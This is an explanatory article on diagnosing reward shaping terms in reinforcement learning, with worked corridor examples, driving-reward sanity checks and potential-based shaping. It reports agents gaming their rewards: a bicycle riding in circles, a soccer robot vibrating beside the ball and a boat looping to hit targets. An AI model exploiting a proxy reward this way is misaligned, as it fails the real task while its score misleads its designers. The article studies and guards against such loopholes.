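# Diagnostic tests for reward shaping terms in reinforcement learning

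## What shaping terms do and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that a designer attaches to events in the agent's surroundings, such as one point for reaching a destination and zero for everything else. Reward shaping is the practice of adding further rewards so that the agent learns the task faster. It often works, and designers of robots and game-playing programs rely on it, but it has also produced agents that collect the added reward and neglect the task. A diagnostic test for an added reward, done on paper or in a training run, can expose this fault before anyone relies on the trained agent.

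The task reward measures what the designer wants achieved. A shaping term is a reward added to it to speed up or guide learning. The agent trains on the shaped reward, which is the sum of the task reward and all shaping terms. At each step the learning algorithm typically receives only this sum, without a breakdown of how much came from doing the task and how much from seeming to get closer to it.

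### States, policies and return

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic arrangement as a loop: the agent chooses an action, the environment responds, and the agent uses what it observes to choose again. A state is a description of the situation at one moment. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. (This assumes that the agent can see the whole state, which is often untrue of real robots.)

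A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, makes these ideas exact. The agent starts in cell 0 and can move left or right, but moving left in cell 0 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 4, the goal, gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. Entering cell 4 also ends the episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Cell 4 is therefore a terminal state, meaning that the episode ends there because of what happened in the task rather than because of a time limit.

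Designers compare policies by their return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less. Each reward is multiplied by a power of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the first move counts in full, one on the second is multiplied by 0.9, one on the third by 0.81 and one on the fourth by 0.729. The goal is four moves from the start, so an agent that moves right on every move has a return of 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729. An agent that wastes two moves arrives on move six and gets 0.9⁵, about 0.590, and one that never arrives gets 0. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every state. Here, that policy is to move right in every cell.

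### Why rare rewards are hard to learn from

The corridor gives a sparse reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that rewards matching a task's true measure of performance are often sparse and can be hard to learn from. Until an agent first reaches the goal by chance, it receives only zeros, so nothing in its experience favours one action over another.

This is not a great obstacle in the five-cell corridor, where an agent that moves left or right at random needs 20 moves on average to reach the goal. If the goal were at cell 100, the average would be 10,100. Tasks in which a mistake wipes out earlier progress are far harder. If every left move sent the agent back to cell 0, a random agent would need 30 moves on average to reach cell 4 and about 2.1 million to reach cell 20.

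Even after an agent reaches the goal by luck, it has to work out which of its many earlier moves deserve the credit. This is called the temporal credit assignment problem. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, treats shaping as a remedy for this problem and traces the idea to animal training. A trainer can teach an animal to press a lever sooner by feeding it whenever it approaches the lever than by waiting for it to press the lever by chance, because each useful action is rewarded at once. In a program, shaping adds a number to the task reward on each move. The added rewards also change what the agent tries next. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, points out that an agent that mostly repeats what has been rewarded so far will start exploring the promising states earlier.

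Shaping can improve learning substantially. Laud trained a simulated two-legged walker with and without shaping, averaging ten trials of each. After 10,000 episodes, the unshaped learner walked a little under 8 metres and the shaped learner more than 10. The shaped learner took only 2,000 episodes to surpass the unshaped learner's best policy. But Laud first had to divide the shaping rewards by four. At full size, they were sometimes misleading about an action after an unlucky random outcome, which made learning unstable. Such hand adjustment is normal. Booth and colleagues describe experts designing dense rewards, which are given on many steps and not only at the end, by ad hoc trial and error.

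### Three failures

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. They report, in a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), that the agent ended up riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half. Klassen reduces the case to a row of states in which every move gives a reward of −1, a move in the right direction adds 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. One step forward and one step back then net +1, so without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough will outscore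 one that reaches the goal.

Later versions of the bicycle story differ on what went wrong. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the bicycle circles near the goal and collects reward for moving towards it, a fault that a matching penalty for moving away would fix. In Parr's lecture, the rider gets an added reward for balancing and can keep collecting it without ever risking a turn towards the goal. Fixing that requires weighing the balancing reward against the reward for reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm's own words support the first explanation, that the penalty for moving away was missing.

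*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a soccer robot whose designers added a reward for touching the ball, since a player has to reach the ball to score. The robot learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate, touching it repeatedly. Parr's explanation is that the accumulated reward for touches outweighed the reward for scoring. How often an agent can collect a reward matters as much as the reward's size. If a goal is worth 1 and a touch 0.01, for instance, a hundred touches equal a goal, and a vibrating robot can make them quickly with no opponent to beat.

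OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but gives no direct reward for progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, so the score alone would not have revealed the problem.

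The boat fits this group slightly awkwardly because OpenAI added nothing to the game. It trained the agent on the existing score and assumed that the score reflected the aim of finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) presents the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which is a fair reading of what the game's points are for. Strictly, though, the agent had no separate task reward for a shaping term to compete with. The case is good evidence that agents find loops like this one, but weaker evidence about what happens when a designer adds a bonus to a sound task reward.

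All three agents were rewarded for a means to an end and could collect that reward repeatedly without reaching the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for the means can be enough to cause this. In its example, a final goal gives a large reward M, a stepping stone just before it has a true reward of −1 per visit, and the agent must wait a long time before it can get back to either. Suppose a faulty reward function gives M/20 at the stepping stone instead. If M is 100 and a full round trip takes 500 steps, an agent that goes all the way averages about 0.2 per step under the faulty reward, while one that stays on the stepping stone averages 5. Under the true reward, the agent that stays gets −1 per step, the worst result possible in that environment. The proof covers only this small example, and it concerns average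 reward over an endless run, not a discounted episode. The two conditions the paper identifies are still useful warning signs: the final goal is hard to revisit, and the stepping stone is easy to revisit or stay on.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues traced several well-known faults of this kind to the form of the added reward, and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, usually a guess at how close the state is to success. For a move from state s to state s′ the shaping term is then

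γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A potential-based shaping term adds reward when the agent moves to a state of higher potential and subtracts reward when it moves back, so the agent cannot gain by repeatedly leaving a state and returning to it. Such terms have policy invariance, which means the same policies are optimal with and without them.

According to Parr, everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper, but recent work on the same two tasks suggests a more mixed picture. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) describes a soccer robot that is rewarded for reducing its distance to the ball and the ball's distance to the goal. It is not rewarded for touching the ball, and twitching beside the ball shortens the distance but then lengthens it again. The robot receives these rewards only while it has the ball continuously in view, because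 a bad estimate of the ball's position could otherwise produce reward for progress that never happened. The designers also switch off the approach term when a good dribble sends the ball ahead of the robot, because the term would otherwise punish the robot for the increased distance.

*CycleRL* (2026) gives its learned bicycle controller a constant reward for every time step the bicycle stays in operation. This reward is not a difference of potentials, and it could encourage the controller to stand still. To prevent that, *CycleRL* gives more weight to the rewards for following the commanded speed and heading. That may well be enough, but the weights were chosen by judgment and guarantee nothing. Whether they suffice depends on how much of the tracking reward the agent can earn, so terms like this one are most in need of testing.

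### Two candidate terms for the corridor

Suppose a designer is considering two shaping terms for the agent in the five-cell corridor. The first gives a bonus b for every step right and no penalty for stepping left, similar to the reward in the first bicycle experiments. The second is potential-based, with Φ(s) = s/4 except at the goal, where Φ is zero, so cells 0 to 4 have potentials 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0. With γ = 0.9, the two terms add the following rewards.

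| Move | Bonus for stepping right | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | b | 0.9 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.225 |
| 1 to 2 | b | 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.200 |
| 2 to 3 | b | 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.175 |
| 3 to 4 (goal) | b | 0.9 × 0 − 0.75 = −0.750 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.300 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.275 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.25 = −0.250 |
| left in cell 0 | 0 | 0 |

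The shaping term subtracts 0.75 when the agent enters the goal, cancelling the shaping reward it received for getting as far as cell 3. This looks like a mistake because it penalizes the move the designer wants, but the task reward of 1 arrives on the same move, so the agent still gains 0.25. If the potential at the goal were not set to zero, the episode would end before any of the earlier shaping reward was cancelled, and the leftover potential would act as an extra reward for stopping there.

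### Four questions

A diagnosis of either term, or of any other, has to answer four questions:

1. Can an agent collect the term without finishing the task?
2. Can anything undo the term's effects?
3. Is the best policy the same with the term as without it?
4. Do the answers still hold after the environment changes?

The rewards in the bicycle, soccer robot and boat examples all let the agent keep collecting reward without finishing the task. Whether an agent can do this doesn't determine whether the best policy has changed. A one-time reward for passing a checkpoint on the longer of two routes can't be collected repeatedly, and the agent still finishes, but the longer route may now earn more total reward. The corridor agent can always collect b by pacing back and forth, but if b is small enough, walking to the goal still earns more.

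"Undo" has two senses, and a shaping term can pass in one and fail in the other. In the first, an agent that gives up its progress within an episode also loses the reward it received for making it. The bonus fails here because an agent that steps right and then left is back where it began and keeps b. The potential-based term passes because the 0.25 penalty for stepping back to cell 0, discounted by one move, exactly cancels the 0.225 reward for leaving it. The second sense concerns training. A designer may use a shaping term early on, then remove it and continue with the task reward alone. The table of shaping rewards can't show whether the habits the agent learned from the term will then fade, because that also depends on the learning algorithm and on what the agent still tries after the term is removed.

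Changes to the environment matter because a shaping term is based on its designer's beliefs about the task. The designer of both corridor terms assumed that the goal was to the right. If the goal moves to the left-hand end and the agent starts in the middle, both terms will reward the agent for setting off in the wrong direction. With the bonus, walking away from the goal and back could become the best policy. The potential-based term leaves the best policy unchanged, but as Parr notes, a badly chosen potential can still slow learning and waste exploration.

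## Separating the terms and comparing trajectories by hand

In the corridor example, the designer knows which reward measures the task and which is shaping. Most rewards used in practice are a sum of several terms, often with no record of which are which. A diagnosis therefore starts by listing every term, its weight and the event that triggers it, and marking each term as task reward or shaping. The designer can then compare a few imagined attempts at the task, without a training run, by adding up the reward each would earn.

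*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) offers a rule that designers can use to mark each term as an outcome or a hint: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A penalty for collisions measures an outcome, while a penalty for changing lanes is a hint about how to drive well, and would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Some terms are hard to classify, such as a reward for keeping to the right-hand lane, which is a hint in some US states and reflects a legal duty in others.

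Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined 10 of them closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. Thirteen of the 19 clearly used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. None of the eight closely examined papers that clearly used shaping separated it from the task reward or argued that it was safe, and only two acknowledged using it.

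### Logging each term

The program should also record each term's return separately. The reward that Wang and colleagues published in 2020 for a simulated car shows why. In the preprint of *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated that reward's undiscounted return for three drives, assuming a 1 km route, a speed of 60 km/h and no other vehicle within 20 metres. The returns break down by term as follows.

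| Term | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of episode: 100 for arriving, −50 for a collision or running out of time | −50 | −50 | 100 |
| Penalty for missing the desired speed | 0 | −6,001 | 0 |
| Penalty for covering little distance | −0.2 | −360 | −0.4 |
| Reward for distance from other vehicles | 225 | 2,700 | 450 |
| Total | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |

The total returns alone don't show which terms they come from. The end-of-episode rewards, the clearest task reward here, are equal for crashing and staying parked, but the other terms add up to almost 3,900 more for the crash. Even on the successful drive, about 82 percent of the return comes from the shaping term for keeping away from other vehicles.

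The same log is useful during training. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends keeping shaping in a separate function and plotting the task return beside the shaped return. If the shaped return keeps rising while the task return stalls or falls, the agent is getting better at collecting hints. Automated reward design already uses part of this idea. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains an agent on it and revises it. It lists 12 systems that use feedback from training, and eight of them give the model statistics on each term. But those statistics don't distinguish hints from outcomes unless someone has marked which terms are which.

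### Discount, time step and endings

To define the problem fully, the designer has to write down the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode, as well as the list of terms. Only one of the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely gave the full reward and all three of the other items.

The effect of a discount factor depends on the time step. Knox suggests calculating how far ahead a reward has to be before it counts for only 10 percent of its value. With steps of 0.1 seconds, this is 22.9 seconds at γ = 0.99 and 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9. One of the surveyed driving agents trained with 0.1-second steps and γ = 0.9, so a collision five seconds away counted for about half a percent of its penalty. Knox also advises recording two discount factors, one for judging the finished policy and one for the learning algorithm, which often needs a lower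 value to learn stably. For episodic tasks, he recommends no discounting when judging the policy. A potential-based term has to use the learning algorithm's discount factor, because the agent trains with it.

Changing when an episode ends can reverse which of two trajectories scores higher. Another surveyed reward, for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. With a time limit of 20 seconds, a car that never moves gets −1, while one that crashes halfway across gets −10.1. If the limit were longer than 202 seconds, never moving would score lower than crashing, with the same rewards. The designer should also record whether an episode ends at a terminal state or a time limit. No reward follows a terminal state, but an agent stopped by a time limit should still count the estimated value of the state it had reached.

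### When nobody has agreed on a task reward

Driving, like many practical tasks, has no agreed task reward. People find it hard to score attempts consistently, but they can often say which of two is better. Knox sketches a way to build a task reward from such judgments, while stressing that no best practice exists yet. The designer picks the fewest outcomes that separate good attempts from bad ones, finds a reward for each that adds up correctly over an episode, and adjusts the weights until the reward ranks outcomes, and gambles between them, as people do. It helps if the return has a plain meaning. For example, an undiscounted reward of −1 per step until the goal makes the return the negative of the time taken. A reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise makes the expected return the probability of winning.

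Even an obvious outcome can be hard to turn into a number. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a car for the share of its route that it completes. A service that always drops passengers halfway would then score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second. They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, which removes the need for arbitrary weights. Some of the prices exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a driving agent this way.

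A more modest option is to score only finished attempts. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) used landing time for a simulated lunar lander and distance travelled for walking robots. The agents never trained on these scores, so sparsity didn't matter.

### The eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first five reveals a fault, and failing any of the last three suggests there may be one.

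| Check | Sign of trouble | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | A term rewards a way of doing the task, and nobody has argued that it is safe | Separate the term, use a method with a guarantee, or drop it |
| 2. Preference ordering | The reward ranks two attempts the opposite way from people | Change the reward until the rankings agree |
| 3. Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people would | Adjust the weights to an acceptable risk |
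| 4. Learnable loophole | A trained agent keeps doing something unwanted that the reward encourages | Stop rewarding it |
| 5. Missing attribute | No term measures an outcome that matters | Add one |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | Remove the overlap |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward to make an agent perform better | Tune only a separate shaping term, or correct the measure of the task |
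| 8. Incomplete specification | The description lacks the full reward, discount, time step or ending conditions | Write them all down |

Running the second and third checks on the task reward alone and then on the shaped reward can show whether the shaping term is causing a problem. If only the shaped reward fails, the shaping term is the cause. If both fail, removing the shaping term won't be enough to fix the problem.

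### Preference orderings

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. The second check is to take two trajectories for which people would agree on which is better, and see whether the better one has the higher return. For driving, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that everyone affected would prefer the car to stay parked.

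The calculation was possible for nine of the ten closely examined rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing game, so the standards of real roads don't apply to it. The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 per metre of progress and subtracts only 0.00002 for a wrecked car. Crashing halfway along a 1 km route returns about 501, while staying parked returns 0. A fixed collision penalty of 600 would correct the ranking on this route, but on a 2 km route the crash would again have the higher return, because half the distance is worth 1,000.

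These sums depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they omit discounting, which nearly all the agents used in training. They are still precise enough when the gap is 500 points. One wrongly ranked pair proves that a reward is flawed, but a flawed reward can still rank some pairs correctly, so the designer should try several.

Some tools automate the comparison. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a system that screens new rewards by checking whether they rank saved successes above saved failures. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested a numerical measure of how closely a reward agrees with human rankings in a study with 11 practitioners.

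### Indifference points

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still accept far too many crashes. The third check measures how much risk it accepts. Take three trajectories: a bad one A, a safe one B and a good one C. At some probability p, the reward rates B exactly as highly as a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise:

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A),

where G is the return. This p is the indifference point. The reward favours the gamble whenever the chance of success is higher than p.

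In an invented example, a warehouse robot gets 15 for delivering a crate, −40 for dropping it halfway and −5 for staying at the dock all day. If p is the probability of delivering the crate, setting out and staying have the same expected reward when 15p − 40(1 − p) = −5, which gives p = 35/55, or about 0.64. Setting out therefore has the higher expected reward even if the robot drops one crate in three.

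Suppose the designer adds a shaping term that gives 20 for each half of the route completed. A delivery now returns 55 and a drop returns −20, so the break-even delivery probability p satisfies −5 = 55p − 20(1 − p), which gives p = 0.2. The robot should now set out even if it drops three crates in four. The penalty for dropping a crate hasn't changed, but the shaping term makes setting out worthwhile at a much higher drop rate.

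We can also choose p first and solve the equation for the return for a drop. If one drop in a thousand is acceptable, p has to be 0.999, and without the shaping term the return for a drop has to be about −20,000.

For driving, Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per collision. The intersection reward described earlier gives −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying put and 0.8 for getting across, so p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which is about five successful crossings per crash. If the crossing is 20 metres long, driving has a higher expected return than staying put as long as the car travels at least 110 metres between collisions.

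The only other reward that had passed the crash test, for a system called LeTS-Drive, came out at about 1 km. (The paper prints a return of −515.71 for this crash, but its result is consistent with the return of about −2,342 that the published reward formula gives.) Even under this reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 and its driving would still score as acceptable. The estimate for human drivers could be wrong by a large factor without changing the conclusion.

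Designers who choose their own weights settle on different levels of risk. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 people tuned a reward for the same simulated lunar lander, and their weights for crashing and for landing safely varied widely.

Requiring human-level safety through the reward may be impractical, because beginners crash often. Under a heavy penalty, a beginner may correctly learn that not moving is its best option and never get the practice it needs. For example, with a penalty of 20,000 per drop, the warehouse robot would average about −10,000 per attempt if it succeeded half the time, against −5 for staying at the dock.

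Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use explicit shaping. They also point out that no single lenient penalty solves the problem, because the penalty that deters crashes without deterring driving depends on the agent's current skill. They propose setting the task reward at the right level of risk, then training with a small collision penalty that rises to its full value as the agent improves. This is sound in principle, since the agent ends up training on the correct reward. But they didn't test it, and they leave learning from rewards that pass these checks to future work.

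### Learnable loopholes

In the fourth check, the designer takes a trained agent's trajectory that contains the unwanted behaviour, edits it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

Suppose the corridor agent steps right, steps back, and then walks to the goal, arriving on move six. The edited trajectory goes straight there in four moves. With a bonus of b = 0.5 for each step right and γ = 0.9, the detour returns 2.48 and the direct walk 2.45, so the bonus favors the detour. With b = 0.3, the direct walk returns 1.76 and the detour 1.73. The direct walk also has the higher return under the potential-based term, as it does under the task reward alone. The extreme case of a bonus favoring a detour is a loop that the agent can repeat without ever finishing.

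A designer can also script bad behaviour by hand and check how much reward it earns. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did this with the standard rewards for making a simulated humanoid walk and crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned at least three quarters of the available reward, and two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural. To test whether the reward or the learning algorithm was at fault, the researchers scripted two policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned comparable rewards, which shows that the fault was in the reward.

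Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that designers noticed the blatant ones during development and adjusted the reward. Subtle loopholes are easier to miss. In one racing game, the agent's reward fell as it moved away from the middle of the track. The agent's designers reported that it failed to take the best racing line partly because it always tried to stay in the centre.

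### Missing and redundant attributes

Outcomes that a reward doesn't measure have no effect on the score, so an agent can score well while causing serious harm. Knox and colleagues judged that all ten rewards they examined closely left out at least one outcome that matters in driving, such as passenger comfort or obeying the law, though they call this exercise highly subjective. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot scored well on the standard reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

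Redundant terms give too much weight to the outcomes they share. If one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair costs, damage to the car counts twice. The designer can split the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and damage to the car, then drop the last part because the repair term already covers it.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards. All eight had used trial and error, in which they trained an agent, looked at the result, adjusted the reward and trained again. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested the effects of this method in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). In their small grid game, food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The task reward counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A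 designer can replace this reward with any four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers trained ten agents on each of 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the task during training. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. Identical rankings would have a correlation of 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Changing the discount factor gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience alters the agent's estimates, gave 0.11. Comparisons between four learning algorithms, using 107 rewards, ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Unlike the discount factor, the learning rate can't change which policy is best, so the learning-rate result is the clearest evidence of overfitting, meaning that a reward suits one training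 setup and not others.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, an hour to design a reward and train the best agent they could. When food and water were in opposite corners, 53 percent submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, compared with 17 percent in the easiest layouts.

The study also found that 15 of 22 participants (68 percent) had overfitted their reward to their algorithm or settings. These 22 had tried several rewards and settled on one that worked in the easiest layouts. For each of the 15, a reward they had rejected did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. The study didn't rerun the participants' own algorithms, so this is more direct evidence that the final rewards were fragile than of why they were fragile.

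The invalid rewards came mainly from scoring each state by how good it seemed, which 83 percent of participants did. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this sensible-sounding ranking is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step. Comparing the expected return of staying with that of going to eat could have revealed this before training. Almost all participants (97 percent) shaped their reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task reward alone.

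Knox and colleagues consider tuning by trial and error legitimate in two cases. The first is when the designer tunes a shaping term that is separate from the task reward, because shaping is part of the solution method rather than the problem definition. The second is when the designer learns something about what the task should reward by watching an agent, and changes the task reward only to reflect that. Booth and colleagues likewise advise defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting to help the algorithm learn.

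A designer can automate the tuning if the task score stays fixed. Dierkes and colleagues tuned shaping weights and algorithm settings for a simulated humanoid and judged every combination by how far the humanoid walked. With one algorithm, tuning both together gave a median score of 6,033, compared with 5,284 for tuning only the weights and 4,881 for tuning only the settings. In the lunar lander, the best weight on distance from the landing pad depended strongly on the algorithm's settings. A designer who changes the algorithm should expect to retune the shaping weights but should leave the task reward unchanged.

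## Can the term be collected without finishing the task?

Comparing a few trajectories by hand can miss an exploit. With a bonus of 0.3 for each step right in the corridor, walking straight to the goal returned more than taking a detour at the start. But an agent that walks to cell 3 and then paces between cells 3 and 2 forever gets a return of 1.85, compared with 1.76 for finishing. To rule out exploits, a designer has to compare finishing with every behaviour that never finishes.

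A shaping term passes this test if

highest shaped return without completing the task < shaped return of completing it.

The right-hand side is the shaped return of the policy that is best under the task reward. The inequality has to hold from every state the agent can reach and still finish from, because an exploit may become worthwhile only partway through an episode. If it holds, a policy that never finishes can't be the best under the shaped reward, though the agent may still finish by a worse route than before. When outcomes are random, both sides are expected returns, and policies that finish only occasionally need a separate comparison.

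*GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds the inequality into the reward for a model that walks through a simulated city based on Grand Theft Auto V. The reward comes once, at the end of the attempt. A success earns 1, and a failure earns up to 0.3, depending on how much closer to the goal the agent ended up. Attempts of more than 100 rounds lose 0.1. The worst success therefore earns 0.9 and the best failure 0.3, and pacing gains nothing because only the final distance counts. The agent can still do better by not finishing when finishing is risky. For example, an agent beside the goal may be able to finish only by a move that puts it back at its starting distance if it fails. If that move works less than 30 percent of the time, the agent earns more on average by staying where it is.

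Per-step rewards are harder to keep within bounds. They usually break the inequality by making it worthwhile for the agent to wait, end the episode early or loop.

### Waiting and ending early

If the corridor agent gets a reward c on every move, pushing against the wall in cell 0 forever returns c/(1 − γ) = 10c, while walking to the goal returns 0.729 + 3.439c. Pushing against the wall is better once c exceeds 1/9, or about 0.11, even though the goal is worth 1. The constant reward in *CycleRL* carries this risk, as does a reward for being near the goal rather than for getting nearer.

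A penalty on every step removes the agent's reason to wait, but it can also make quitting better than finishing the task. Suppose cell 0 has an exit that ends the episode, and every move, including the one through the exit, carries a penalty of k. Leaving at once returns −k and walking to the goal returns 0.729 − 3.439k, so leaving is better once k exceeds about 0.30. An untrained agent that moves left or right at random takes much longer to reach the goal, so leaving is better for it once k exceeds about 0.042. A penalty of 0.1 would therefore pass the completion test but could still teach an untrained agent to quit.

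*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) describes this risk for robot navigation, where an agent that can't yet reach the goal reliably has an incentive to end the episode immediately. The remedy is to add a reward for getting nearer to the goal at the start of training, then fade it out. By the time that reward is gone, the agent has learned that continuing the episode can lead to a large reward, and it keeps going.

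Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, may have encountered the same problem with a simulated robot arm that has to reach past two pillars. In preliminary runs, hitting a pillar ended the episode, and the policy trained without the paper's extra safety term ended up colliding in 100 percent of episodes. Hao then let episodes continue after a collision. At the published weights, an arm 20 centimetres from its goal loses 0.25 reward per step and a collision subtracts 0.2, so crashing early could lose less reward than a long attempt. Hao doesn't test whether this caused the collisions.

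Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, give a check that covers both waiting and quitting. It applies to tasks in which every state is a goal, an obstacle or background, and reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the attempt. The rewards should satisfy

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal.

The middle term is the return for wandering in the background forever. The right-hand inequality makes reaching the goal better than wandering, and the left-hand one makes wandering better than hitting an obstacle.

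Putting the three rewards in a sensible order isn't enough. With −1 for lava, −0.9 for background and 0 for the goal, wandering forever at γ = 0.9 gives a return of −9, so stepping into lava for a reward of −1 can be better. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rewards for a small grid, all ranking lava below background and background below the goal. For 90.5 percent of them, the best policy was worse than some other policy by a strict standard, in that the other was at least as likely to have reached the goal by every time step and no more likely to have hit lava. The check is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since rewards of −1, −0.1 and 1 narrowly fail it and still produce a policy that no other beats in this way.

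### What a loop pays

A loop brings the agent back to the state it started from, so along the way the potential rises by exactly as much as it falls. A one-sided bonus pays for every rise and charges nothing for a fall. Its total over the loop, before discounting, is the sum of the rises, which is half the total change in potential:

bonus per loop = ½ Σ |Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)|.

This is positive for every loop on which the potential changes at all, so every such loop is a positive cycle.

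Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive this result in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) and apply it to a grid in which the agent has to turn before it can change direction. Moving one cell and back takes six actions and yields a reward of up to 0.118. At γ = 0.99, repeating this forever yields 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0. Ignoring the time limit, the same arithmetic gives an agent next to the goal about 1.1 for entering it and about 1.9 for moving back and forth. None of the 20 agents they trained with such a bonus learned the task.

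For a potential-based term, the discounted sum over a loop of L steps is

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)].

Every state along the way contributes twice. Arriving at s_t adds γᵗΦ(s_t), and leaving it subtracts the same amount. Only the ends are left, giving γᴸΦ(s_L) − Φ(s₀). On a loop s_L is s₀, so the sum is

(γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀).

In the corridor, stepping from cell 3 to cell 2 and back gives −0.300 + 0.9 × 0.175 = −0.1425, which equals (0.81 − 1) × 0.75, so the agent loses a little on every round trip.

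The same cancellation applies over a whole episode. An agent that reaches a terminal state gets a total discounted shaping reward of −Φ(s₀) whichever route it takes, because terminal states have zero potential. An agent that loops forever gets the same total in the limit, as long as the potential is bounded. The term therefore adds the same amount to both sides of the completion inequality and can't reverse it.

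Single steps can still pay, even when the agent makes no progress. The potential-based term splits into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracketed term measures progress. The remaining term adds a small positive reward on every step where the potential is negative, as it is when a designer uses minus the distance to the goal. For example, let the corridor potential run from −1 in cell 0 to 0 at the goal. An agent pushing against the wall in cell 0 gets 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 on every step, and the discounted sum of these rewards over an endless episode is 1. Walking to the goal also collects 1 in shaping, plus the task return of 0.729, so finishing is still better by exactly the task return.

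Adding up the same rewards without discounting is misleading. A hundred pushes against the wall total 10, while a successful walk totals 2.15. A designer checking a potential-based term has to discount the rewards, or they may reject a sound term. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, an agent that stays at its starting distance until the 324-step limit collects about 3.24 in these small rewards, compared with about 0.1 for a successful 20-step episode.

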